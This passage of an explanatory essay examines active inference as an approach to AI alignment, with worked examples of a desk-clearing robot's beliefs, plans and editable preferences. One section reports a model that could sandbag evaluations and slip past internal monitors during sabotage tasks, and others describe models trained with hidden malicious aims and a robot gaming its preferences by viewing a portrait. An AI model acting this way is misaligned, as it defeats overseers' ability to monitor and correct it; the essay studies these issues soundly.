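# Active inference as a route to aligned AI and safe multi-agent systems

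## How an active inference agent perceives, plans and pursues goals

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. Neuroscientists, chiefly Karl Friston of University College London, developed it from the mid-2000s onward as an account of the brain, and researchers in machine learning and robotics have since adopted it to build artificial agents. Its central idea is that an agent has a probabilistic model of its world, and both perceives and acts to keep its observations in line with that model. The model also includes the agent's goals. An agent that needs warmth has a model in which warmth is likely, and it acts to make that prediction come true. The idea that perception is a kind of inference is much older, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it began with Hermann von Helmholtz. Active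 inference added the postulate that action optimises the same objective as perception and learning.

Some proponents now argue that artificial agents of this kind would be easier to align, meaning it would be easier to get them to pursue what the people who build, use or live with them want. A designer has to express an aim in a form a machine can use, such as a reward, a set of examples or a written instruction, and a capable system can satisfy that form without achieving the aim. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every bare desk will also clear desks whose owners needed what was on them. Active inference expresses the aim as a probability distribution inside the agent's model, so judging the safety claims requires understanding what that model contains and how the agent uses it to choose actions.

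### The generative model

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. The states are hidden because the agent can't observe them directly and must infer them from its observations. In the simplest and most common version, time moves in steps, there are finitely many possible states and observations, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. This version is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source Python library in which a user specifies one of these models with four arrays, labelled A, B, C and D.

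A robot that has to clear a desk might find a stack of papers. The papers are either rubbish or something the owner wants, and the robot cannot tell for certain by looking.

The likelihood array A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The robot's A specifies that its owner is pleased when rubbish is in the bin, upset when wanted papers are in the bin, and neutral when the stack is still on the desk. It might also record that the top sheet is crumpled in 60% of rubbish stacks and 40% of wanted ones.

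For each action, B gives the probability of a transition from any state to any other. Discarding moves the stack from the desk to the bin, and none of the robot's actions turns rubbish into wanted papers.

D is the agent's belief about the state of the world before it has observed anything. Here it assigns equal probability to "rubbish" and "wanted". Throughout this literature, "belief" means a probability distribution over some variable and does not imply that the agent holds an opinion.

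A, B and D describe how the world behaves, and experience can show them to be wrong. C, the prior preferences, gives high probability to the observations that the agent is supposed to bring about. For the robot, let C be 0.80 for a pleased owner, 0.19 for a neutral one and 0.01 for an upset one. The 0.80 expresses a preference for pleased owners rather than a forecast that four in five will be pleased. C therefore plays the role of the reward function in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by maximising a numerical score. Heins and colleagues give the example of body temperature, in which a model assigns high probability to observing 37 degrees and the agent's preferences are met when it observes that temperature. They also point out that preferences matter only when the agent chooses among plans, because only future observations are still undetermined.

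A user of the library can let C change over time or leave it out, in which case the software treats all outcomes as equally preferred. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a mathematical synthesis of the theory, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) suppose that animals, by contrast, are born with some preferences that experience cannot revise, such as those about body temperature and blood oxygen. The rest of the model does change in their scheme, and the agent learns A by counting. Each time it observes something, it adds to the tally linking that observation to the state it believes it was in, and the tallies set the probabilities.

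Useful models are larger than the robot's, and designers usually split the hidden state into separate factors, such as what an object is and where it is. If each factor has 1,000 possible values, the agent can store two lists of 1,000 probabilities instead of a table of a million. The split, like any other part of the model, may not match the world. Heins and colleagues distinguish the generative model, which the agent uses to plan, from the generative process, which is the environment that actually produces the observations. The two can have quite different structures.

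### Perception: variational free energy

When the robot sees that the top sheet is crumpled, it should revise its even odds. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but it requires the total probability of the observation, summed over every way it could have come about. For all but small models, that sum is too large to compute. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values, for which the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms.

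Active inference uses a standard workaround from machine learning called variational inference. The agent picks a belief Q from a manageable family and adjusts it to make a computable quantity, the variational free energy F, as small as possible:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation and P(s) is the agent's belief before the observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. E_Q is an average weighted by Q. The first term is the complexity of the new belief, meaning how far it is from the old one. The second is its accuracy, meaning how well it accounts for the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so an agent minimises it by finding a belief that accounts for the observation well and stays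 close to the old belief.

F is never lower than −ln P(o), the surprise of the observation. Surprise is large when the observation has a low probability under the model, whether or not anything feels surprised. F equals the surprise when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior.

We can check the robot's example by hand. If the robot ignores the crumpled sheet and stays at even odds, complexity is zero and F is 0.714 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it becomes certain that the papers are rubbish, accuracy improves but complexity rises to 0.693, and F is 1.204. F is lowest, at 0.693, when the robot gives a 60% probability to rubbish and 40% to wanted. This minimum equals the surprise of an observation that had a probability of one half under the model, so in this case the belief is exactly the one given by Bayes' rule. That belief now replaces D as the robot's starting point for what comes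 next.

### Planning: expected free energy

Perception concerns observations that have already arrived. To choose what to do, the agent takes each available plan (the literature calls a plan a policy), uses B to predict the states it would lead to and A to predict the observations, and then scores the result. The score is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better. One way to write it is as risk plus ambiguity:

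G = KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ C] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (H, for entropy) that would remain about the observations even if the agent knew the hidden state. Ambiguity is high in a dark room, where the agent can't see what is around it. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues give switching on a light as the typical way to lower it.

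The other form subtracts expected information gain from the negative expected log preference:

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, plan) ‖ Q(s | plan))]

The first term is small when the plan leads to outcomes the agent strongly prefers, and log preferences can be read here as rewards. The second is how much the agent expects the plan's observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. This term is subtracted, so a plan scores better when the agent expects to learn more from it. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley consider this split perhaps the most important of the many available, because it separates pursuing goals from seeking information.

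When risk is defined over outcomes, as it is here, the two forms are algebraically equal. Risk is the negative expected log preference minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Ambiguity is the part of that entropy that would remain if the state were known, so adding it to risk leaves the negative expected log preference minus the expected information gain. In their synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues also define risk over hidden states, and that version differs from this one by a term they take to be close to zero.

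The robot can now choose to discard the stack, leave it, or ask the owner. Asking carries no penalty and reveals whether the owner wants the papers. The robot then discards the stack if it is rubbish and leaves it if it is wanted. The calculation scores only the owner's final reaction, so the owner's answer affects the score only by changing what the robot does next.

- Discarding leads to a pleased owner with probability 0.6 and an upset one with probability 0.4. Risk is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.80) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01), or −0.173 + 1.476.
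- Leaving the stack leads to a neutral owner for certain. Risk is ln(1/0.19).
- Asking leads to a pleased owner with probability 0.6 and a neutral one with probability 0.4. Risk is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.80) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.19), or −0.173 + 0.298.

Ambiguity is zero throughout, because in this model the kind of papers and their place settle the owner's reaction.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Negative expected log preference | Expected information gain | G (nats) |
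|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.303 | 0 | 1.976 | 0.673 | 1.303 |
| Leave | 1.661 | 0 | 1.661 | 0 | 1.661 |
| Ask | 0.125 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.673 | 0.125 |

So G is about 1.30 for discarding, 1.66 for leaving and 0.13 for asking, and the robot asks. Asking has a lower G than discarding because it replaces a 40% chance of an upset owner with a 40% chance of a neutral one. The information term is 0.673 for both plans, since the robot learns what the papers were either way. If it discards them, it finds out from the owner's face.

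The information term does reverse the order of the other two actions. On preferences alone, leaving the stack (1.661) beats discarding it (1.976), but discarding comes out ahead once information is credited. A robot with these numbers and no way to ask would discard papers that it thinks are 40% likely to be wanted, partly because doing so would reveal whether they were.

To turn scores into a choice, the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G). That yields 66% for asking, 20% for discarding and 14% for leaving. A 20% chance of discarding is too high, but implementations usually multiply G by a precision factor first. With pymdp's default factor of 16, the probability of discarding falls below one in a hundred million. The basic scheme scores fixed sequences of actions, whereas "ask, then act on the answer" is a branching plan, so this example simplifies by treating it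 as a single option with the follow-up built in.

Researchers have not settled where expected free energy (G) comes from or whether an agent needs it. Heins and colleagues assume it, giving the model a prior under which plans with low G are more probable. De Vries derives it from ordinary variational free energy, but only after adding priors that favour informative observations. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats the agent's task as predicting its own future sensations and does not use G. A designer can therefore adjust how strongly the agent seeks information. For example, pymdp has separate switches for the preference and information terms. Turning off the information term would make the robot prefer leaving the stack to discarding it.

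### Self-evidencing and the Markov blanket

An agent is self-evidencing when its perception and action raise the evidence for its model, meaning the probability the model assigns to the agent's observations. Minimising variational free energy fits the model to what the agent has observed, and minimising expected free energy leads the agent to seek observations that the model makes probable. For a living thing, the model's most probable observations are those of a creature that is alive, at the right temperature and with enough oxygen, so gathering evidence for the model amounts to staying alive. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) generalises this to anything that persists as a distinct object and defines intelligence as the capacity to gather such evidence.

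To treat something as a distinct object, the theory needs a boundary. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings so that each influences the other only through the blanket. Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings. For a bacterium, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues identify the sensory states with the cell membrane and the active states with filaments inside the cell. Where to draw the boundary is partly the modeller's choice. Simulations of people commonly draw it around the brain, which makes the person's arms part of the outside world.

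These two ideas come from the free-energy principle, the claim from physics and neuroscience that anything that persists can be described as if it minimised surprise under a model. De Vries writes that the derivation assumes noisy dynamics, a long-run steady state and a Markov blanket, and that even then, reading the internal states as beliefs about the outside is an interpretation the dynamics do not force. An engineer who builds an active inference agent designs its internal states to be beliefs, and does not need the physics to do so. The desk-clearing robot, for example, runs on four arrays and a scoring rule.

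### The safety proposals

Most proposals to use active inference for AI safety come from Friston and various co-authors, many of them at the AI company VERSES. The 2022 white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* lists VERSES as an affiliation for all twenty of its authors. Independent writers such as Roman Leventov have also made proposals.

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that active inference agents are explainable, because any difference in behaviour between two agents appears explicitly as a difference between their models, and that a user can write an agent's goals and commitments directly into its model. They add that minimising expected free energy makes an agent averse to risk, which they regard as crucial where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in robot-assisted surgery. In *Possible Principles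 for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues propose that an agent could align itself with people by inferring their models of the world, which contain their preferences, and then acting to fulfil those preferences while being cautious about making anyone worse off. Friston and colleagues argue that agents with parts of a generative model in common can share beliefs, and that collective intelligence, with humans as full participants, can develop from their shared narratives and goals.

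## Reading an agent's beliefs and goals from its model

If people could see what an AI system believes and is trying to achieve, they could correct a false belief or a bad goal before the system acted on it. This is hard with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights that training sets and nobody assigns a meaning. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) argues that active inference avoids this difficulty. The variables in a generative model have explicit labels, so an auditor can read from the model's structure how each one contributes to a decision. The paper says that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem", because it gives people direct access to the agent's beliefs and to how the agent updates them. All seven authors list VERSES as an affiliation, and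 the paper contains no simulations.

### Auditing the desk-clearing robot

Suppose the desk-clearing robot cannot ask its owner questions. It finds a stack of papers with a crumpled top sheet and throws the stack away, and the owner, who wanted the papers, demands an explanation. An auditor can read in the model the 60% probability the robot assigned to the stack being rubbish and the expected free energy (G) of each plan. The auditor can also rerun the calculation with a different observation.

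| Top sheet | Probability of rubbish | G for discarding | G for leaving | Plan with the lower G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 40% | 2.18 | 1.66 | Leave |
| Not visible | 50% | 1.72 | 1.66 | Leave |
| Crumpled | 60% | 1.30 | 1.66 | Discard |

So the crumpled sheet determined the robot's choice. By trying more values, the auditor would find that the robot favours discarding whenever it puts the probability of rubbish above about 51%. If G contained only the preference term, the threshold would be 67%. An owner may well think that 51% is too low a threshold for destroying papers, and the designer now knows which term lowered it. The auditor can also trust this explanation, because the software used the same arithmetic to choose the action.

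The auditor has to read the whole model, though, not only C. C gives the robot's preferences over outcomes, but the planning model that Albarracin and colleagues describe also has an array, E, that gives preferences over plans and works like a habit. Suppose the robot again has the option of asking, and E assigns 0.8 to discarding and 0.1 to each of the other two plans. The robot multiplies these numbers by e^(−G), and the probability of discarding rises from 20% to 67% even though C hasn't changed.

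### Agents that explain themselves

Only someone fluent in such models can read the arrays, so Albarracin and colleagues propose an agent that can explain its decisions to everyone else. They take the core of the design from a three-level model that Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues published in 2021. The bottom level perceives the world and chooses physical actions. It passes its beliefs up to the middle level, which treats them as data and controls the agent's attention. The top level also treats the middle level's beliefs as data, and infers where the agent's attention is.

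In these models, attention is the precision of the likelihood array A, meaning how much weight the agent gives to its observations. Doubling the precision for the top sheet squares the probabilities in A and rescales them, so a crumpled sheet would raise the robot's belief that the stack is rubbish to 69%. At zero precision, that belief would stay at 50% whatever the sheet looked like, and the robot would leave the stack. A robot that modelled its own attention could therefore report that it had acted without looking properly.

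The final component is an interface, perhaps a large language model, that would translate the agent's beliefs and decisions into ordinary sentences. Nobody had built the complete system. As a proof of concept for self-report, Albarracin and colleagues cite *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (Parr and Pezzulo, 2021), which adds a second model on top of the one an agent uses to choose its plans. The second model predicts which plans the agent will select, using hypotheses about why it would select them.

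An explanation of this kind is an inference about the agent's own behaviour, and it can be wrong. Suppose the robot's higher model contains two possible reasons for an action, either that the robot thought the papers were rubbish or that it thought they were wanted. Under this model, the robot discards a stack 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. If the two reasons start out equally likely, observing the robot discard a stack raises the probability of the first to 90%. But the lower level had put the probability that the papers were rubbish at only 60%, and the robot discarded the stack partly to gain information. The higher model can't report that reason because its hypotheses don't include it.

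The three-level design passes the lower level's actual beliefs upward, which would remove some of this error. A language model that puts the result into words could add more, since it is a neural network whose workings are hard to inspect. If the agent's model is small, an auditor can catch such mistakes by comparing the explanation with the model's arrays.

### When the agent learns its own model

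The robot is easy to audit because a designer decided in advance that its hidden states would be "rubbish" and "wanted". An agent in an open-ended environment has to learn which states to distinguish, and the learning process doesn't name them. Swapping the robot's two states throughout A, B and D changes none of its predictions or actions. A variable with ten values has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, all with the same free energy.

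The learned structure may also be only one of several that fit the data equally well. Da Costa and colleagues point out in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that this can happen even with infinite data. They recommend that an agent keep probabilities over many structures instead of committing to one, which guards against overfitting but leaves the auditor with more than one model to read. The number of possible structures grows extremely fast, from 25 causal networks for three variables to 543 for four and more than four quintillion for ten.

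An auditor can still name a learned state by looking at the observations it predicts, but the name may not fit. Suppose the robot has learned one state that predicts no complaint after it discards a stack of papers, and another that predicts a complaint. The auditor reasonably calls the first state "rubbish". But of every 100 stacks that drew no complaint, 20 were wanted papers whose owners were on holiday. If the robot later gives "rubbish" a probability of 90%, the auditor can read that belief correctly and still mistake it for a 90% chance that the papers are rubbish. The actual chance is 72%, assuming every stack in the other state was wanted.

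Cameras cause a different problem, because a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms and no array can list the probability of each one. Designers often use a neural network to calculate these probabilities, which makes that part of the model as hard to read as any other network. Da Costa and colleagues expect that neural networks used to represent complicated dynamics "would likely hinder interpretability", and they suggest building such dynamics from simpler pieces. For a ball on a pool table, one variable records whether the ball is in the open or at one of the four walls, and a linear equation describes its motion in each case. An auditor can understand each equation, but more complicated motion has to be divided into more cases, and an auditor may not be able to make sense of several thousand equations together.

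They also think neural networks could speed up inference. A network can learn to guess the belief that a slow calculation would produce. The auditor could still read the belief, but would have to redo the slow calculation to check whether the evidence supported it.

Even a model with no neural networks can be too large to understand. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the transition array B has ten million entries. An agent with five actions that plans ten steps ahead has almost ten million plans to score. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, concludes that in complex environments numerical preferences are "no more transparent than neural network weights".

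An entry in the array B is always the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, whereas a single network weight has no such fixed role. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish mechanistic transparency, where every internal variable has a defined role in the calculation, from semantic transparency, where people can interpret the variables as beliefs and desires about something. A large learned model built from explicit arrays keeps its mechanistic transparency but may lose much of its semantic transparency.

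Da Costa and colleagues treat interpretability as something a designer has to secure. They set four requirements for what they call a universal generative model, one that could explain any natural environment:

- The family of possible models must be expressive enough to approximate any natural interaction between an agent and its surroundings.
- The family must be coarse enough that an agent can search it with a realistic amount of computation.
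- Each model must be interpretable, so that people can easily understand the agent's behaviour from it.
- Each model must support fast action, perception and learning.

They acknowledge a tension between expressiveness and tractability. Models written as computer programs, for instance, can express almost anything, but it is unclear how to keep the number of possible programs small enough to search. They suggest a hierarchy of the discrete models described earlier, stacked on similar models for continuous quantities. They say only that it "may be interpretable", and they expect it to be insufficient for many purposes.

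The same tension affects interpretability. A coarse model is easier to search and read, but it may leave out a distinction that matters to the people overseeing the agent. The robot's two states do not distinguish a signed contract from a takeaway menu that the owner would like to keep, so no audit could reveal how the robot weighs one against the other. The paper cites AXIOM, a system that learns explicit models of the objects in arcade games, as evidence that interpretability and good performance can go together, but those objects are far easier to tell apart than the contents of a desk.

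### Beliefs written in ordinary language

Wen, a researcher at IBM, tries to make larger models readable by replacing the numbers with sentences. The agent is built around a large language model, and its A, B, C and D are statements in English. For example, a statement in A might be that a grid with diagonal symmetry should have matching elements across the diagonal, and a preference in C might be to keep solutions simple "with 95% confidence" while passing all the tests. The language model reads these statements, proposes plans and ranks them by reasoning in words about the terms of expected free energy. The formulas for free energy have several equivalent forms, so the agent works through two of them and repeats the process until its conclusions agree.

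People could read such an agent's stated goals, but it is much less clear whether those goals would control its behaviour. In the desk-clearing robot, C enters the formula for G, so changing C changes the scores by a known amount. In Wen's design, a sentence affects the agent's actions only through the language model's weights, which also carry tendencies from training. Two agents with identical statements but different language models could therefore behave quite differently. The "95% confidence" is a phrase that affects the model's output in some way, but no calculation has to be consistent with it.

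The agreement check isn't conclusive either, because the same network produces both lines of reasoning and can make the same mistake in each. Wen warns of a similar risk in Constitutional AI, a method of training language models to follow written principles, where a model may learn to give safe-sounding answers unconnected to how it behaves. He thinks active inference gives stronger guarantees because it rests on a mathematical principle. But the mathematics applies only if the agent actually minimises free energy, and a language model that discusses the formula in words may not be doing that.

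Wen presents no experiments and lists the value of natural language for transparency as an open question. He proposes to test the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and to score interpretability by how human-like the agent's reasoning looks. A plausible account could then score higher than an accurate one. A more informative test would change one stated preference and check whether the agent's choices shift as expected. It would then keep the statements fixed, change something they do not mention, and check the choices again.

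AI companies already face this problem with the chain of thought, the text a language model writes to work through a question before it answers. They monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, which works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

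Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing. In OpenAI's broader alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and the company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

The text may also become less informative as designs change. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Wen's agent would also depend on a language model, so the same doubts would apply to its written beliefs.

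### Looking inside a neural network

The alternative is to examine the network's internal activity directly. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents its current state as a long list of numbers, called an activation. For every layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the model's later output, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, which converts an activation h into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary:

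lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activation into a score for each word, norm rescales the activation, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens ranked "Soccer" high just before the model named its choice. When they replaced the soccer component of the activation with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The lens can also reveal computation that never appears in the output. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones. In two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, it picked up words connected with the hidden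 aim, such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

The part of the activations that the lens can read never accounts for more than 10% of their variance, but it has an outsized effect on what the model can report. For a typical concept, about 6–7% of the representation lies in this part. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only that portion for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

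The readable part still leaves out things that affect the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense. It chose suitable words, so it was using the tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked directly when the events took place. If the lens doesn't show a consideration, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the consideration played no role. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

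An explicit generative model offers more complete coverage than this. Its arrays contain everything the agent uses to plan, so an auditor can read all of it if the arrays are small enough. Their roles are also known from the start, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had to discover by experiment which parts of the network do what. But learned states in an active inference model lack the word that the Jacobian lens attaches to each direction it picks out. The swapping experiment suggests how an auditor could supply one. To test whether a learned state means "rubbish", the auditor could set the robot's belief to that state and see what the robot predicts and does. This would be easier in an explicit model than in a neural network, but it would not have exposed the owners on holiday unless the auditor also checked the papers themselves.

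The Jacobian lens also works on language models already in use, whereas Da Costa and colleagues describe learning causal models of the world at scale as a relatively open challenge.

### Measuring agency in other systems

Wilson and colleagues suggest applying active inference to AI systems that were not built on its principles. They borrow the idea from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model agent that reproduces a patient's symptoms and then look for the parameters that explain them. Similarly, they hope to describe an AI system's agency by identifying the beliefs and preferences behind its actions. They define an agent as something that acts on its own beliefs and desires, chooses actions that follow rationally from them, and does so in a way an observer can explain.

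They illustrate the idea with a simulated T-shaped maze. Cheese is in one arm and an electric shock in the other, with equal probability. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't get out. The researchers measure the agent's control with a quantity called empowerment, the largest amount of information that its choice of action can carry about its next observation:

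Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the next observation, I is the mutual information between them, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. At the start, left and right lead to the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In an arm, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. After the agent visits the cue, all three actions have different, predictable outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

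Wilson and colleagues call these low, intermediate and high agency, and argue that each needs a different kind of governance. In their view, physical constraints are enough for agents with no empowerment, while highly empowered agents require people to influence their preferences. However, the same agent with the same preferences can have all three values within two moves, so the measure describes the agent's situation at least as much as the agent. The measure also depends on how the designer encodes observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that in the version of the maze that comes with the pymdp software, where observations include the agent's position, empowerment is at its maximum from the beginning.

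They set the agent's beliefs by hand and tested no existing AI system. With a language model, an auditor could not simply look up the probabilities that the calculation needs, and would have to infer them from behaviour. Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. If they cannot ask, a desk-clearing robot that thinks the stack is 60% likely to be rubbish and values information will discard it, and so will a robot that thinks it is 70% likely to be rubbish and places no value on information. An observer could not tell the two robots apart, but a designer who wanted to stop them from throwing away wanted papers would have to change a different part of the model in each.

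## Changing an agent's goals by editing its prior preferences

An active inference agent keeps its goals in C, the prior preferences, and uses C only to score plans. If an auditor finds a bad goal, a designer can rewrite C, and the agent applies the new preferences to its next decision. Developers usually have to retrain a neural network to change its goals, because nobody can separate them from everything else the weights encode. De Vries treats the agent's model of the future as a product of separate factors: one predicts events, one holds the preferences, and the rest favour plans that yield information. Replacing the preferences does not change the other factors.

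A reinforcement learning agent that plans with an explicit world model and a separate reward function can be given new goals in the same way, by replacing the reward function. The advantage therefore comes from explicit planning, and active inference is one way to do that planning.

### One edit to the desk-clearing robot

When the desk-clearing robot cannot ask its owner, it discards a stack with a crumpled top sheet, which it thinks is 60% likely to be rubbish. To make the robot more careful, the designer lowers the preference for an upset owner from 0.01 to 0.001. Preferences have to sum to one, so the designer adds the spare 0.009 to "neutral", which rises from 0.19 to 0.199. The new scores are:

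- Discarding: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.80) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.001), or −0.173 + 2.397.
- Leaving: ln(1/0.199).

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| G for discarding | 1.30 | 2.22 |
| G for leaving | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| Probability of discarding, at pymdp's default precision | 99.7% | 0.006% |
| Belief in "rubbish" above which the robot discards | 51% | 70% |

The robot now leaves the stack. A, B and D have not changed, so it still believes the papers are probably rubbish and predicts the same reactions from the owner. Nearly all of the difference comes from cutting the preference for an upset owner tenfold, which adds 0.4 × ln 10, or 0.92 nats, to the score for discarding.

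As a side effect, the edited robot will never discard a stack without asking, because a crumpled sheet raises its belief only to 60%. If the owner is away, the desk will stay covered in rubbish. The designer can at least calculate this before deploying the robot. Going further and setting the prior preference for "upset" to zero would make G infinite for every plan that has any chance of upsetting the owner.

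Other parts of an agent can counteract an edit to its preferences. The edit doesn't change a habit stored in the array E, and if a designer had saved computation by training a neural network to imitate the robot's old choices, they would have to retrain it.

Some evidence suggests that changing preferences alone can redirect a larger agent. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to model simulated worlds, froze the weights, and then let only the preferences change. The agents' behaviour changed too, and agents kept exploring when the researchers removed their accumulated preferences. But some of those preferences were over learned hidden states, so a designer would have to identify those states before writing a particular goal into such an agent.

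### Four ways to write the same goal

Two versions of C can specify the same goal and still produce different behaviour. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested this in a simulated three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. It always knew which square it was on but had to learn where each move would take it. Only six of the 256 possible move sequences reach the goal.

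The researchers varied C in two ways. A hard goal puts almost all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spreads it over the grid, with more on squares nearer the target. With goal shaping, the agent also prefers a different square at each step, and these squares form a path. Without it, the same preferences apply at every step. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

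| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, without shaping | A sharp drop in success around episode 50, then a recovery; 15% of all time steps spent at the goal |
| Hard, without shaping | A smaller drop around episode 50, then a recovery; 14.2% of all time steps spent at the goal |

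The last two percentages are better than they look, because even a perfect agent would be at the goal only 20% of the time. The shortest path uses all four moves, so the agent reaches the goal only on the last of five steps. The difference between the two percentages is small for a test with ten agents in a tiny grid.

The failures without shaping come from risk, the term meant to steer the agent to the goal. Torresan and colleagues found that it sometimes favoured plans that miss the goal. Suppose the agent has a hard preference of 0.92 for the goal square and 0.01 for each of the other eight. A plan that reaches the goal on the fourth move has a risk of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61, for each of the three steps on unwanted squares and 0.08 for the step at the goal, which adds up to 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried another plan, and thinks it is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares at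 every step, that plan has a risk of 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total, so it scores better. Shaping removes the problem because the successful plan then matches the preferred square at every step, and its total risk falls to 0.33.

Da Costa and colleagues rely on the risk term to make an agent cautious, but in these simulations it also steered agents toward plans whose outcomes they could not predict. The agents did learn where those plans led, and they usually still reached the goal because they chose the move with the most support across all plans instead of following the single most probable plan.

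Shaping also had a drawback, because agents with a marked path learned less about the rest of the grid than those without one, which eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues kept each agent's preferences fixed throughout, so they did not test an edit, but their result suggests a limit on what editing C can achieve. C specifies where the agent should go, and the agent uses B to work out how to get there. If a designer moves the goal to a part of the world that the agent has never explored, the agent will need to learn more before it can pursue the new goal well.

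### Preferences that miss what people want

De Vries sees an advantage of active inference in that preferences are part of the model and need no separate reward design. Torresan and colleagues disagree, arguing that specifying C amounts to designing a reward function, and that soft and hard goals correspond to the dense and sparse rewards of reinforcement learning. The example of the desk-clearing robot supports their view. Its model does not distinguish a signed contract from a takeaway menu, so the designer would have to add that distinction before any edit to C could protect the contract.

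*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes several ways to specify an agent's preferences. Designers can define them over observations, but few do so for agents that see through cameras, because a preferred image is hard to match. They can also define them over hidden states, or reuse the reward signal from an existing reinforcement learning task, which explicitly reintroduces reward design. Alternatively, the agent can learn its preferences, as it does from expert demonstrations in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021).

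An agent can also satisfy preferences over observations by controlling what it observes. Suppose the owner keeps a smiling self-portrait on the wall that looks the same as the owner through the robot's camera. Turning to the portrait then guarantees the observation "pleased owner". After the edit, that plan has a G of ln(1/0.80), or 0.22, against 1.61 for leaving the stack and 2.22 for discarding it. The ambiguity term doesn't prevent this, because it penalises unpredictable observations and the portrait always looks the same. The robot learns nothing about the papers by looking at the portrait, but the plan satisfies its preferences well enough to have the lowest G without any information gain.

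A designer could instead define the preference over the hidden state, so that the robot prefers the owner to be pleased, whatever the camera shows. This works if the robot's model distinguishes the owner from the portrait. If the robot has learned that a smiling face in view means a pleased owner, it will turn to the portrait and infer that the owner is pleased.

### Preferences that drift

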